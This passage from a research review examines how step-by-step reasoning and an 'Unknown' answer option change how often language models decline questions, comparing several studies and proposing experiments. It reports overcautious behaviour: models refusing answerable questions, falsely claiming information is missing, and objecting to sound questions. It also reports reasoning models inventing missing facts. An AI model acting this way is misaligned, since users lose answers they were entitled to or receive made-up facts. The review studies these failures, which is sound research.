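| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B (chat) | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

The paper reports that correct abstention fell by 24% on average. The figures above show that this means 24 percentage points, or roughly a third of the chat models' rate. Correct abstention fell even on the maths and science questions, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most heavily. The reasoning models often made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem.

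Comparing each model with its own parent rules out differences in size and original training data. But when a reasoning model finished reasoning or reached its limit, the team added a cue such as "Final Answer:" and let it continue. This cue, which the chat models did not get, may have pushed the reasoning models towards giving an answer. An appendix shows the DeepSeek model's results on the maths and science questions with and without the cue, but the researchers discuss only its effect on the length of the reasoning, not on how often the model abstained. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that the team could use only through its public interface, had a correct-abstention rate of 66%, the same as the Llama chat model.

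Abstention precision was close to 1 for most models on most of the datasets. The researchers took this to mean that models rarely abstain too much, and focused on the correct-abstention rate instead. For example, if half the questions in a dataset were unanswerable, a model with a correct-abstention rate of 66% and a precision of 95% would wrongly decline about 3.5% of the answerable ones. This suggests that wrongful abstention is uncommon on ordinary prompts, but it doesn't show whether reasoning training raised or lowered the false-abstention rate. A decrease seems more likely, since the reasoning models abstained so much less on the unanswerable questions.

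The team also tried to find out which stage of training was responsible. They used Tülu 3, a family of models built from Llama 3.1, because its developers released a copy after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good replies, and preference optimization trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model practises on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems.

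| Stage completed | 8B model: accuracy | 8B model: correct abstention | 70B model: accuracy | 70B model: correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Preference optimization | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Verifiable rewards | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |

The researchers hypothesize that rewarding a model for clear-cut correct answers teaches it to answer even when it should not. The last stage reduced correct abstention by only one or two points, which is weak support for this explanation of a 24-point gap. However, developers of dedicated reasoning models usually train them for much longer on tasks with clear-cut answers.

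By contrast, the smaller model's correct abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few such prompts. However, Tülu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, which also supplied some of the benchmark's questions.

### Changing how much a model thinks

*AbstentionBench* varied how much a single model, s1.1, reasoned by stopping it after between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model's accuracy improved, but it abstained correctly less often on a set of unanswerable maths word problems and no more often on the questions adapted from GSM8K.

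More reasoning generally reduced correct abstention in the models that the team could control directly, but it did not do so steadily in o1. On graduate-level science questions, o1's correct-abstention rate was 63% at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On the two maths sets, the rate varied by no more than three percentage points.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models, without access to search, on factual questions that do have answers. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". Another model marked each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and people who checked 300 of these labels disagreed with two.

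More thinking made some models answer more often and others less often. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers at high effort than at low effort on all three question sets, with reductions of 1.7 to 8.0 points, mostly because it declined more questions rather than finding the right answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, it declined 93.1% of the questions that it no longer got wrong at high effort.

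By contrast, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points as its reasoning grew more than eightfold, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one trace, the model first suggests that a scientist received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then mentions lists and a CV that it could not consult, and ends "fairly sure" of the year, which is wrong. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, in which long reasoning builds up support for an early guess.

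They also argue that thinking longer cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. In their notation, I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c), which means that, for a question c, the reply R cannot carry more information about the true answer A than the trained model p contains. The inequality limits accuracy but does not determine how often a model will abstain, which they treat as something to measure.

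Their most relevant data come from an appendix that compares six models with reasoning switched on and off. It lists correct and incorrect answers, and the rest are abstentions. FRAMES, the second question set, contains questions that take several steps to answer, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

| Model | SimpleQA abstentions: reasoning off | SimpleQA abstentions: reasoning on | FRAMES abstentions: reasoning off | FRAMES abstentions: reasoning on |
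|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4% | 43.7% | 75.0% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.6% | 37.3% | 16.1% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.3% | 29.5% | 58.0% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.5% | 27.8% | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.1% | 66.7% | 27.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.4% | 63.5% | 54.4% | 47.6% |

Abstention rose in six of the twelve comparisons and fell in the other six. Reasoning most clearly removed unnecessary abstentions for GPT-5 on FRAMES. Going from almost no reasoning to a little cut the share of questions it declined from three quarters to a fifth and raised the share it got right from 14.6% to 64.9%. The model evidently had many of the facts already but needed to work through the steps to combine them.

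Where abstention rose, it mostly replaced wrong answers. Qwen3-8B declined an extra 48% of the SimpleQA questions when it reasoned, while its accuracy fell only from 3.8% to 3.3%. Accuracy fell by no more than 0.6 points in any of the twelve comparisons. Some correct answers may still have been lost without showing in these totals, as in the worked example earlier, but the comparisons don't show the large net losses found in Madhusudhan and colleagues' Pop-QA figures. Muhamed and colleagues' test of Claude 4 Sonnet, in which questions came with a passage, also found little change in accuracy as the thinking budget grew.

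A model can abstain because its reasoning was cut short. Zhao and colleagues describe a question about the size of a bail bond. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash's summary of its reasoning broke off while it was still planning how to find the figure, and it replied "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished and gave a confident wrong answer. Checking whether the reasoning ran out of tokens can therefore help explain a rise in abstentions after reasoning is switched on.

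### False abstention in current models

In the most recent of these studies, from October 2026, Wilcox and colleagues measured false abstention directly with a test on Arctic research. They asked each of the eight models all 194 questions three times.

| Models | Share of answerable questions declined |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% |
| Two Gemini models | 6.0% to 6.4% |
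| Three Claude models | 36.1% to 48.5% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% |

The researchers then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one, so that no option was right, and asked again. If the models had been abstaining because they detected that no option was right, abstention should have risen sharply. It rose by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The largest increases were 11.1 points for ChatGPT Astra and 10.8 for Claude Fable 5.1, and only these two remained statistically significant after a correction for testing eight models. Most of the abstentions thus reflect each model's general caution about Arctic science.

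All eight models ran at high reasoning effort, with no low-effort run for comparison, so the study cannot show whether reasoning raised or lowered the rates of false abstention. Those rates ranged from almost zero to very high, even among models from the same company.

### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in where the reasoning came from, whether the model had permission to abstain, and what the researchers scored.

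| Study | Source of the reasoning | Permission to abstain | Correct abstention | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madhusudhan and colleagues | Prompt | Listed as an option | Rose | Rose |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Prompt | Separate method decides | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |
| *AbstentionBench* | Training | No added instruction in the main test | Fell | Not reported |
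| Zhao and colleagues | Reasoning mode switched on | In the prompt for four of six models | Not tested | Rose or fell, depending on model and questions |

The choice of score explains part of the disagreement. In Madhusudhan and colleagues' data, correct and false abstentions rose together, so the same replies support both the claim that reasoning prompts improve abstention and the complaint that they cause unnecessary refusals. Gourabathina and colleagues' measure combines missed and false abstentions, which could be why their verdict on reasoning prompts is negative. But scoring cannot explain why Madhusudhan and colleagues' results conflict with those of *AbstentionBench*. Both studies measured the correct-abstention rate, which rose in the first and fell in the second.

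The difference between prompted and trained reasoning fits those two studies better. Prompting a chat model to list its considerations may produce reasons for doubt, whereas training that rewards correct answers may lead a model to answer despite such reasons. This is conjecture, and Zhao and colleagues' results don't fully fit it. All their models had been trained to reason, yet turning reasoning on raised abstention in some and lowered it in others. On FRAMES, the two Qwen3 models changed in opposite directions.

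Permission to abstain greatly affects how often models do so. When Zhao and colleagues told GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to answer only if sure, both declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. When they also dropped it for Qwen3-8B, that model answered more than 90% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly. But permission to abstain does not determine whether reasoning raises or lowers abstention. In the comparison above, GPT-5 mini had no such permission, and its abstentions on SimpleQA rose from 2.6% to 37.3% when it reasoned, while GPT-5 had permission and abstained less when it reasoned.

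The reason a question is unanswerable may matter too. In Abstain-QA, a question is unanswerable because every real option is wrong, and checking the options one at a time is a good way to notice that. In the *AbstentionBench* maths problems, a number is missing, and a model solving the problem step by step will need that number and may invent it. None of these studies tested this explanation by giving the same models both kinds of question under both prompts.

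Only Madhusudhan and colleagues' standard prompts come close to isolating the effect of a reasoning instruction on whether a chat model declines to answer. Even these prompts differed in other ways, because the direct prompt forbade any explanation and the two prompts required different reply formats. Their harshest prompts were less comparable, because only the direct version also told the model that it was not allowed to solve the problem step by step and should pick the exit option if it did not know the answer. Gourabathina and colleagues added a reasoning instruction to otherwise ordinary prompts, but used separate methods to determine when to abstain.

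## How an "Unknown" option makes models decline questions they can answer

Every question in Madhusudhan and colleagues' tests included an option to abstain, so their results cannot show how many of the false abstentions depended on that option. Ling and colleagues instead asked for step-by-step reasoning in all their main prompts and changed only whether "Unknown" was a permitted answer. On true-or-false logic questions, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by an average of 19.8 percentage points, and the models declined 34.5% of the questions even though the prompt contained the facts needed to answer them.

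The researchers argue that the models often know the answer and that the "Unknown" option overrides it at the last moment. They have strong evidence that the option makes models abstain more often, but much weaker evidence that the models knew the answers.

### What adding the option did

The logic questions came from two datasets. FLD is computer-generated, and each question lists odd facts, such as "Kendra is presidential if that greenbottle is a thirstiness", followed by a statement to prove or disprove. FOLIO uses premises that people wrote in ordinary English, and its questions need fewer steps. The team took 500 answerable questions from each dataset, half with the answer "true" and half with the answer "false", and gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

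False abstention was much more common on FLD (38.6% to 69.4%, depending on the model) than on FOLIO (15.4% to 22.2%). The models were still more likely to choose "Unknown" when it was correct, doing so on 85.1% of the questions that the facts left open.

The same addition hardly affected models' answers to four-option questions on science, medicine, general subjects and logic. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model declined more than 7.4% of the questions in any of these datasets.

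The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models. According to a note in the paper, the team used the models through a partner company that runs its own copies, which perform very differently from the public ones.

### Why "Cerulean" worked almost as well as "Unknown"

Ling and colleagues then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, either "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the unrelated word nearly as often as they had chosen "Unknown". The largest difference for any model and dataset was 6.2 points, and the average was 2.5. Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list also made little difference, at most 4.1 points. The researchers conclude that having an extra option triggers the abstentions, whatever the option means.

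However, the instruction in these prompts was still to judge whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined". A careful person given the options True, False and Cerulean would also work out that "Cerulean" stands for "undetermined". The experiment therefore shows that the label matters little when the instruction supplies the meaning. Showing that meaning is irrelevant would require removing "undetermined" from the instruction as well.

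This wording may also help explain why the four-option questions were so different. The instruction for those questions was only to select one of the options, and "Unknown" appeared as option E with no hint that a question might lack an answer. The researchers checked whether the layout was responsible by relabelling the logic answers as A, B and C, which changed abstention by only 1.7 points on average. But this version still used the word "undetermined", so it could not test the effect of the instruction.

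Many of the four-option questions were easy for these models, which scored between 93.8% and 98.8% on the school science set without the extra option. Easiness can't fully explain why they rarely declined, because they also rarely declined questions in the four-option logic set, where they scored only 50.6% to 73.4%. Four real options don't always prevent models from declining, either. Some models often declined the Arctic questions of Wilcox and colleagues, which had the same format, though perhaps because they were uncertain of the answers.

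### Whether the models could have answered

To find out whether the models knew the answers to the true-or-false questions they had declined, Ling and colleagues sent a follow-up message in the same conversation, instructing the model to choose True or False. The models were right 66.1% of the time, and the rate for individual models and datasets ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%.

A model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, so 66% correct does not mean that the models knew 66% of the answers. An appendix to the paper makes the necessary correction. Let α be the share of declined questions that the model can answer, and suppose it guesses on the rest:

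Share correct = α + (1 − α)/2, so α = 2 × share correct − 1

With 66% correct, α is 0.32, because 0.32 + 0.68/2 = 0.66. For individual models and datasets, α ranges from about 0.05 to 0.67. The models would decline about 345 of 1,000 answerable questions. By this estimate, they could have answered about 110 of those and would have had to guess on the other 235.

The researchers call 32% a strict lower bound, but it depends on guesses being right exactly half the time. If 60% of the declined questions had the answer "False", a model that could answer none of them but always guessed "False" would be right 60% of the time. The formula would then wrongly show that it could answer 20% of them. The declined questions could be unbalanced in this way even though the full dataset had equal numbers of true and false statements.

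The follow-up message also gave the models more help than the original prompt. It told them to pay more attention and said that the question "can be reasoned out based on objective factors", which the models had denied.

A correct answer on a rerun doesn't prove that the model had the answer the first time, as one of the paper's cases shows. The premises imply that Jack is human, and one of them is that Jack is either a human or a phone. The model had to judge the statement that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which is false if "either ... or" rules out being both. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned that nothing in the premises forces Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". In the rerun it answered "False", but by then it had ruled out "True" and learned that the question had a definite answer, so it could have reached "False" by elimination.

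The baseline results avoid this problem and suggest a figure lower than 32%. Abstention rose by 34.5 points while accuracy fell by 19.8 points. If the option left the model's other answers unchanged, the model had correctly answered about 57% of the declined questions (19.8 / 34.5) when the option was absent. After the same correction for guessing, the estimated share of declined questions whose answers it knew is only about 15%. This estimate is rough because the option may have changed some of the other answers too.

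Ling and colleagues single out DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-nano on FLD as cases that uncertainty cannot explain. The correction for guessing suggests that it can.

| Model on FLD | Correct without the option | Share known, after correction | Share guessed | Declined with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4% | 56.8% | 43.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9% | 23.8% | 76.2% | 69.4% |

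Neither model declined more questions than the number it would apparently have had to guess on. Matching totals do not prove that each model declined the same questions it would have guessed on, and DeepSeek did better than chance on its reruns. But GPT-5.4-nano, which had the highest abstention rate in the study, got only 52.5% of its reruns right, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

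The "Unknown" option probably keeps the models from giving some answers they could have given, but most of the abstentions seem to replace guesses. They are still false abstentions, because the facts settle every question. When asked whether they had abstained because the question was too difficult for them or because the information was insufficient for anyone, the models chose the second reason 94.6% to 100% of the time. That claim is false whether or not the model knew the answer, so these replies fit the definition of a hallucinated refusal.

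The models' answers may not have identified the real cause. The original prompt had already defined the third answer as "undetermined", so choosing the question as the cause was the only option consistent with their first reply. The alternative also required the model to say that it "gave up".

### Whether the reasoning had reached the answer

If the "Unknown" option makes a model drop an answer it knows at the last moment, the right answer should still appear in the reasoning trace. Ling and colleagues tested this by using DeBERTa to classify whether each trace supported the statement in the question. DeBERTa is a small language model trained to judge whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

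Among traces that ended in an abstention, the classifier found the right label in 40.6%, the opposite label in 37.4%, and neither in the remaining 22% or so. When it did find a label, that label was right only 52.0% of the time, no better than chance. For traces of the same questions without the "Unknown" option, the figure was slightly higher, at 58.2%.

The paper acknowledges that this result cannot show that the answer was still present in the reasoning, but it presents the 40.6% and the 32% from the reruns as two estimates that roughly agree. They are not comparable, because the 32% is corrected for lucky guesses and the 40.6% is not. The equivalent correction, subtracting the traces with the opposite label, reduces the 40.6% to 3.2%.

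The classifier also has trouble with long traces. It can read only 512 tokens at once, so the researchers split each trace into overlapping parts and used the part with the strongest result. A passing remark can therefore outweigh the conclusion, and a trace that ended in doubt can count as having reached an answer. The classifier may also have failed to recognize correct reasoning. Its near-even split therefore doesn't show whether the traces contained the answers, and people would have to read a sample of them to find out.

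In the Jack case, the researchers count the trace as having reached "False" because it says that the premises do not entail the statement. But this only means that the premises don't prove the statement, which is also true when the answer is "Uncertain". The model never showed that the statement was false, so "Uncertain" was a natural conclusion from its incomplete reasoning.

In another printed case, the mistake is clearly in the reasoning itself. The question is whether Kendra is presidential. Without the "Unknown" option, GPT-5.4-nano combined five of the listed facts and correctly answered "True". With the option, it wrote, "No fact in the list states that the greenbottle is a thirstiness", and concluded that it could not derive the answer. No single fact states this, but four of them together imply it. This is the same mistake as in the example of Bob's birthplace. The mistake came well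 before the final answer, so a last-moment override is unlikely to explain it.

The researchers also studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model with 33 layers that process the text in turn. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state at each layer into probabilities for the next word, as though that layer were the last. Allowing "UNKNOWN" as an answer made that word much more probable, mainly in the last eight layers.

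This is weak evidence for an override. The comparison prompt allowed only "PROVED" or "DISPROVED", so the probability of "UNKNOWN" was bound to start low and rise once the prompt allowed it. A late rise might occur for any newly permitted answer. The researchers did not look for "true" or "false" in the middle layers, and they call a direct test the natural next step. The prompts also asked for a single word with no reasoning, so the experiment can't show what happens at the end of a reasoning trace.

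The probe also barely separated the questions on which the model abstained from those it got wrong when the option was absent. Ling and colleagues take this to mean that the probability of "UNKNOWN" is not enough to diagnose the problem. One would also expect this result if the model mostly abstained on questions it couldn't solve.

### Difficulty, instruction tuning and model size

The abstentions were not random. When asked the declined questions three more times, the models declined 66.1% of them all three times. If each reply had been an independent draw at the model's average abstention rate, the figure would have been 8.2%. This consistency doesn't show that the models could have answered, because a model that is stuck on a question would also keep declining it.

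Models abstained more often on harder questions. On FLD, the correlation between the number of proof steps and abstention was 0.32. Abstention could still exceed 20% on problems with one to three steps, so difficulty was not the only factor. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased the abstention rate by at most 7.4 percentage points.

The researchers attribute most of the effect to instruction tuning, which trains a model that only continues text to follow requests. Their evidence comes from two model families. In Olmo, they compared the base model with one copy trained on example replies and another trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows how much allowing "UNKNOWN" as an answer raised its log-probability relative to the other two answers, averaged over the last eight layers.

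| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Average rise |
|---|---|
| Trained on example replies | 13.9 |
| Base model | 4.7 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.63 |

A comparison of base and instruction-tuned models in Google's Gemma family covered four sizes. At the two smallest sizes, instruction tuning raised both accuracy and false abstention. On FLD, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of extra false abstention. The gap in abstention largely closed at the two largest sizes, partly because the tuned models abstained less as they grew and partly because the base models abstained more, so increasing model size does not simply remove the problem.

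Ling and colleagues propose that the training examples mix abstentions on questions that have no answer with abstentions on questions that were too hard for the model. Both kinds end in the same words and receive the same approval, so the model may learn that "Unknown" is acceptable whenever the reasoning gets difficult. This explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from how the finished models behave. Testing it would require training copies of one model with and without the abstentions that came from difficulty.

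### The missing experiment

Ling and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in every prompt, so their study isolates the effect of the "Unknown" option on abstention. It cannot show whether the models would have declined more or fewer questions if asked to answer directly.

The researchers nevertheless recommend extended reasoning as a remedy, although none of their ten experimental settings tests this by comparing more reasoning with less. The Arctic results of Wilcox and colleagues give reason to doubt it, because half of the models often declined answerable questions despite high reasoning effort. Extended reasoning could also worsen performance on unanswerable questions, where *AbstentionBench* found that models trained to reason abstained much less often than they should.

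No published study of written reasoning varies the reasoning and the "Unknown" option separately, using the same model and questions. That experiment needs four prompts, with and without reasoning and, in each case, with and without the option. Each published study covers only two of them.

| | No exit option | Exit option |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Neither study | Madhusudhan and colleagues |
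| Chain-of-thought prompt | Ling and colleagues | Both studies |

Accuracy on the answerable questions is the best basis for comparison, because a model without an exit option has no permitted way to abstain. For each type of prompt, the cost of the option is the accuracy without it minus the accuracy with it. The result of interest is the difference between the two costs:

Extra cost under reasoning = cost under the chain-of-thought prompt − cost under the direct prompt

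A positive result would mean that the "Unknown" option does more harm with the reasoning prompt than without it. A negative result would support the advice to use extended reasoning. A result close to zero would mean that the option prevents about as many answers with reasoning as without it.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest published experiment in *Knowing When to Abstain*, testing models on medical exam questions. They used all four combinations, but their step-by-step prompt also told the model to output only the option, and they scored a single token. The models therefore never wrote out any reasoning, so the results show only the effect of the words "step by step". The table shows results for four of the models on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, with no worked examples in the prompt.

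| Model | Correct, no exit option: direct / step-by-step | Correct, exit option: direct / step-by-step | Abstained: direct / step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% / 52.8% | 38.1% / 27.2% | 38.2% / 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.1% / 52.8% | 54.8% / 45.8% | 13.1% / 15.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.5% / 59.4% | 52.9% / 52.3% | 7.6% / 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% / 70.8% | 68.7% / 68.9% | 2.7% / 1.8% |

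Adding the "Unknown" option lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 16.2 points under the direct prompt and 25.5 points under the step-by-step prompt, a difference of about 9 points. The difference was about 10 points on a second set of medical questions. For the other three models in the table, it was less than one point in either direction. Machcha and colleagues report that the prompt wording had little effect overall, which is true of most of their models but not of Qwen2.5-7B.

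Their data also show why the experiment has to include unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed a key fact from each question, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate rose from 48.9% under the direct prompt to 71.1% under the step-by-step prompt. This increase of about 22 points is the same as on the intact questions, so the step-by-step wording made the model abstain more often without making it better at detecting missing information.

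A version with written reasoning should also limit the role of guessing, and could use the method from *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026). They identified the ten-option maths questions that each model answered correctly in all three runs, then removed the correct option from those questions and counted how often the model abstained. Random guessing would get a ten-option question right in all three runs only one time in a thousand, compared with one time in eight for a true-or-false question.

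To select logic questions that a model can answer, a tester could require five correct answers in a row without the "Unknown" option, which a random guesser would manage about 3% of the time. The tester could also ask about the opposite statement. A model that can prove that Kendra is presidential should reject the claim that she is not, while a model that says "False" whenever it is stuck will get one of the two wrong. The tester should select questions under both the direct and the reasoning prompt, then collect new replies. Questions that the model can solve only with the reasoning prompt should be reported separately, because the model may be right to abstain on them under the direct prompt.

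Deleting one of the five facts that GPT-5.4-nano used in the Kendra proof might not make the question unanswerable, because in the rerun the model found another proof that began with different facts. Both proofs depend on the fact linking the eccentric to the greenbottle, so removing that fact would be better. A logic program should then confirm that no other proof remains.

The exit option must also have the same wording in both prompts being compared. Kim and Jung found that when the prompt gave only the penalties for errors, Gemini-3.0-Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved. The rate fell to 9.1% when the prompt included an instruction to abstain if no listed option was valid. If the wording differed, a researcher could easily mistake an effect that large for an effect of reasoning.

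## How step-by-step reasoning could produce a false claim of missing information

Research on related failures suggests five ways an instruction to reason could lead a model to claim that information is missing when it isn't. None of these studies tested whether models make that claim after a reasoning prompt, so the last step of each explanation is conjecture. More than one explanation could be true, and they predict different results when someone edits the prompt or the reasoning trace.

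### The instruction makes the question seem harder

People rarely ask for a step-by-step solution to a trivial question. If a model has learned this pattern from its training text, "Let's think step by step" may lead it to treat the ferry question as harder than it looks. The model might then reject the obvious sum, look for a complication, and conclude that the question refers to a longer passage.

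Wu, Qiu and colleagues proposed the first part of this explanation in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) to account for some unexpected drops in accuracy. They tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 kinds of task, with and without the step-by-step prompt. The prompt usually helped, but it substantially lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 on ordinary two-digit addition. It also made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 worse at finding the finger positions for guitar and ukulele chords in standard tuning.

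Wu and colleagues suggest that the models may have inferred that these tasks were harder than they were, and then made mistakes by overthinking them. Another possibility they raise is that the models had memorized the answers without being able to derive them, so writing out a derivation introduced errors. They did not test the two explanations against each other, and they measured accuracy, not refusals.

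In Machcha and colleagues' tests on medical questions, one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, declined to answer more questions when the prompt contained the words "step by step", even though it never wrote out any reasoning. The wording must therefore have had an effect of its own, but it is unknown whether it worked by making the questions seem difficult.

Researchers could test whether perceived difficulty causes false abstentions by adding "This is an easy question" to the reasoning prompt and "This is a difficult question" to the direct prompt. If neither sentence changes the false-abstention rate, perceived difficulty is probably not the cause.

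### Looking for faults leads the model to invent them

Worked solutions often begin by checking what the question provides. A model that looks for missing information may report a gap even when the question is complete, especially if the prompt mentions that something could be missing.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, ran a pilot experiment on an explicit instruction of this kind. It used 240 questions that people had asked on Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. The standard prompt asked for an answer in a few words. The challenge prompt also told the model to point out any false assumption "instead of answering". Wagner set the hypotheses and the results that would count as failure before testing Llama 3.1 8B, then repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B.

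With the challenge prompt, Llama objected to 74% of the flawed questions but also to 57% of the sound ones. One of its objections was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, "is not an antibiotic". Qwen objected to sound questions slightly more often than to flawed ones.

| When the model received the challenge prompt | Llama: flawed questions contested | Llama: sound questions contested | Qwen: flawed questions contested | Qwen: sound questions contested |
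|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| For a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| For the 35% that a probe selected | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state after the question and estimates whether the question is sound. According to Wagner, it roughly tripled the precision of the objections. By the usual definition, Llama's precision improved less, from 56% to 75%.

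Wagner concludes that the instruction makes a model more likely to object but no better at telling which questions deserve an objection. A separate check, in which the prompt only asked whether a question rested on a false premise, supports this. Qwen gave "no" an average probability of 93% for sound questions and 84% for flawed ones. It accepted nearly every question when asked directly, but objected to 78% of the sound ones when told to point out faults. Its objections seem to come from the instruction rather than from a settled judgement about the questions.

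Ordinary users would see a larger share of mistaken objections, because only a quarter of the questions in the full dataset rest on a false assumption. With that mix, about 70% of Llama's objections would be to sound questions.

The failure in the pilot is related but different, because the models disputed facts rather than claiming that information was missing. They had no step-by-step instruction and their replies were at most 48 tokens long, so models can evidently invent faults without writing out any reasoning. The pilot helps explain the effect of a reasoning prompt only if reasoning makes models check for faults without being asked. Some reasoning prompts come close to asking for this check, such as Madhusudhan and colleagues' instruction to list every point considered.

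A better test would compare a plain step-by-step prompt with one that also asks the model to check for missing information. If the plain prompt causes just as many false refusals, and the reasoning traces for those refusals contain no such check, then this explanation is wrong. Adding the same request to a direct prompt would show whether the written reasoning contributes to the false refusals.

### A long trace draws attention away from the prompt

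When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the new one. Each head's weights add up to 1, so the hundreds of tokens added by a reasoning trace can leave less weight for the prompt. By the time the model writes its final answer, a detail in the prompt such as the 35-minute crossing may have so little weight that the model answers as if it weren't there.

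The evidence comes from *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models follow instructions that are easy to check, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. On IFEval, a set of 541 such prompts, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of all but one of the models. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed, from 90.6% to 90.2%. The decline is more surprising because the reasoning prompt explicitly told the models to think about the constraints.

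After reading more than 1,500 cases, the researchers found that reasoning helped with formatting and unusual wording requirements. It made responses worse when the model focused on the content and failed to follow a simple rule, or when it added a helpful explanation that broke one.

They then measured how much attention the answer paid to the words that stated the requirements. For each layer of the model, they averaged the weight on those words over all the tokens in the answer, which gives a value β. The attention drop is

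Δβ = β without reasoning − β with reasoning

The drop was positive in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average drop was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse, particularly in the early and middle layers.

A positive drop is weak evidence by itself, because adding text almost guarantees one. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-token prompt, each token would get 1%. After 300 tokens of reasoning, each prompt token would get 0.25%, even if the model had overlooked nothing. The difference between the better and worse answers is more informative, but it is still a correlation, because Li and colleagues did not change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed.

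Their data on length also count against the simplest version of the explanation, which is that longer traces cause the failures by taking more attention from the prompt. If that were so, the longest traces should have done the most harm. But the correlation between a trace's length and its effect on the score was close to zero for most models and stayed between −0.18 and 0.15 for all of them.

Forgetting a rule about commas is also very different from claiming that the crossing time is missing. A model that overlooks a number could just as easily make one up, as the reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* often did when a number really was missing.

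The traces can provide some evidence of whether the model lost attention to the prompt. If a trace correctly states that the crossing takes 35 minutes and then ends with a request for the crossing time, loss of attention to the prompt is an unlikely cause, because the figure is in the recent text. It is also unlikely if the false claim appears in the first sentence or two, before the trace is long enough to draw attention away from the prompt. A more direct test is to repeat the original question between the trace and the final answer. If the model still makes the false claim as often, distance from the prompt isn't the cause.

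### An early doubt hardens as the trace goes on

A model generates each sentence of its trace from everything before it, including its own mistakes. If it writes early on that "the crossing time is not given", it may later treat this as a fact, repeat it, and refuse to answer because of it. This resembles the confirmation bias that Zhao and colleagues described, except that the model in their example gave an answer instead of refusing.

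In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of reinforcement in factual errors. They wrote questions about the technical standards for internet protocols, because these documents let them check every claim. Some of the questions contained deliberate mistakes. They then compared reasoning traces that led to correct answers with traces that led to made-up ones.

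| Average per trace | Correct answers | Made-up answers to sound questions | Made-up answers to questions with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| Explicit reflections on earlier steps | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words, such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |
| Hesitations, such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.31 | 1.42 | 2.06 |

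Lu and colleagues' data don't clearly show that reflection amplifies errors, as they conclude, by making the model more confident in a false claim each time it returns to it. The closest match to the ferry question is their set of questions without mistakes. On these, traces with made-up answers contained about twice as many reflections as correct traces, but they were also longer, and the increase per claim was only about 50%. More importantly, they repeated their key claims hardly any more often than the correct traces did. The clear rise in repetition came from questions that contained mistakes, where the model may have been echoing the user.

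It is also uncertain whether the hesitation causes the mistakes. A model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question will probably hesitate more and make more mistakes, even if the hesitation does no harm.

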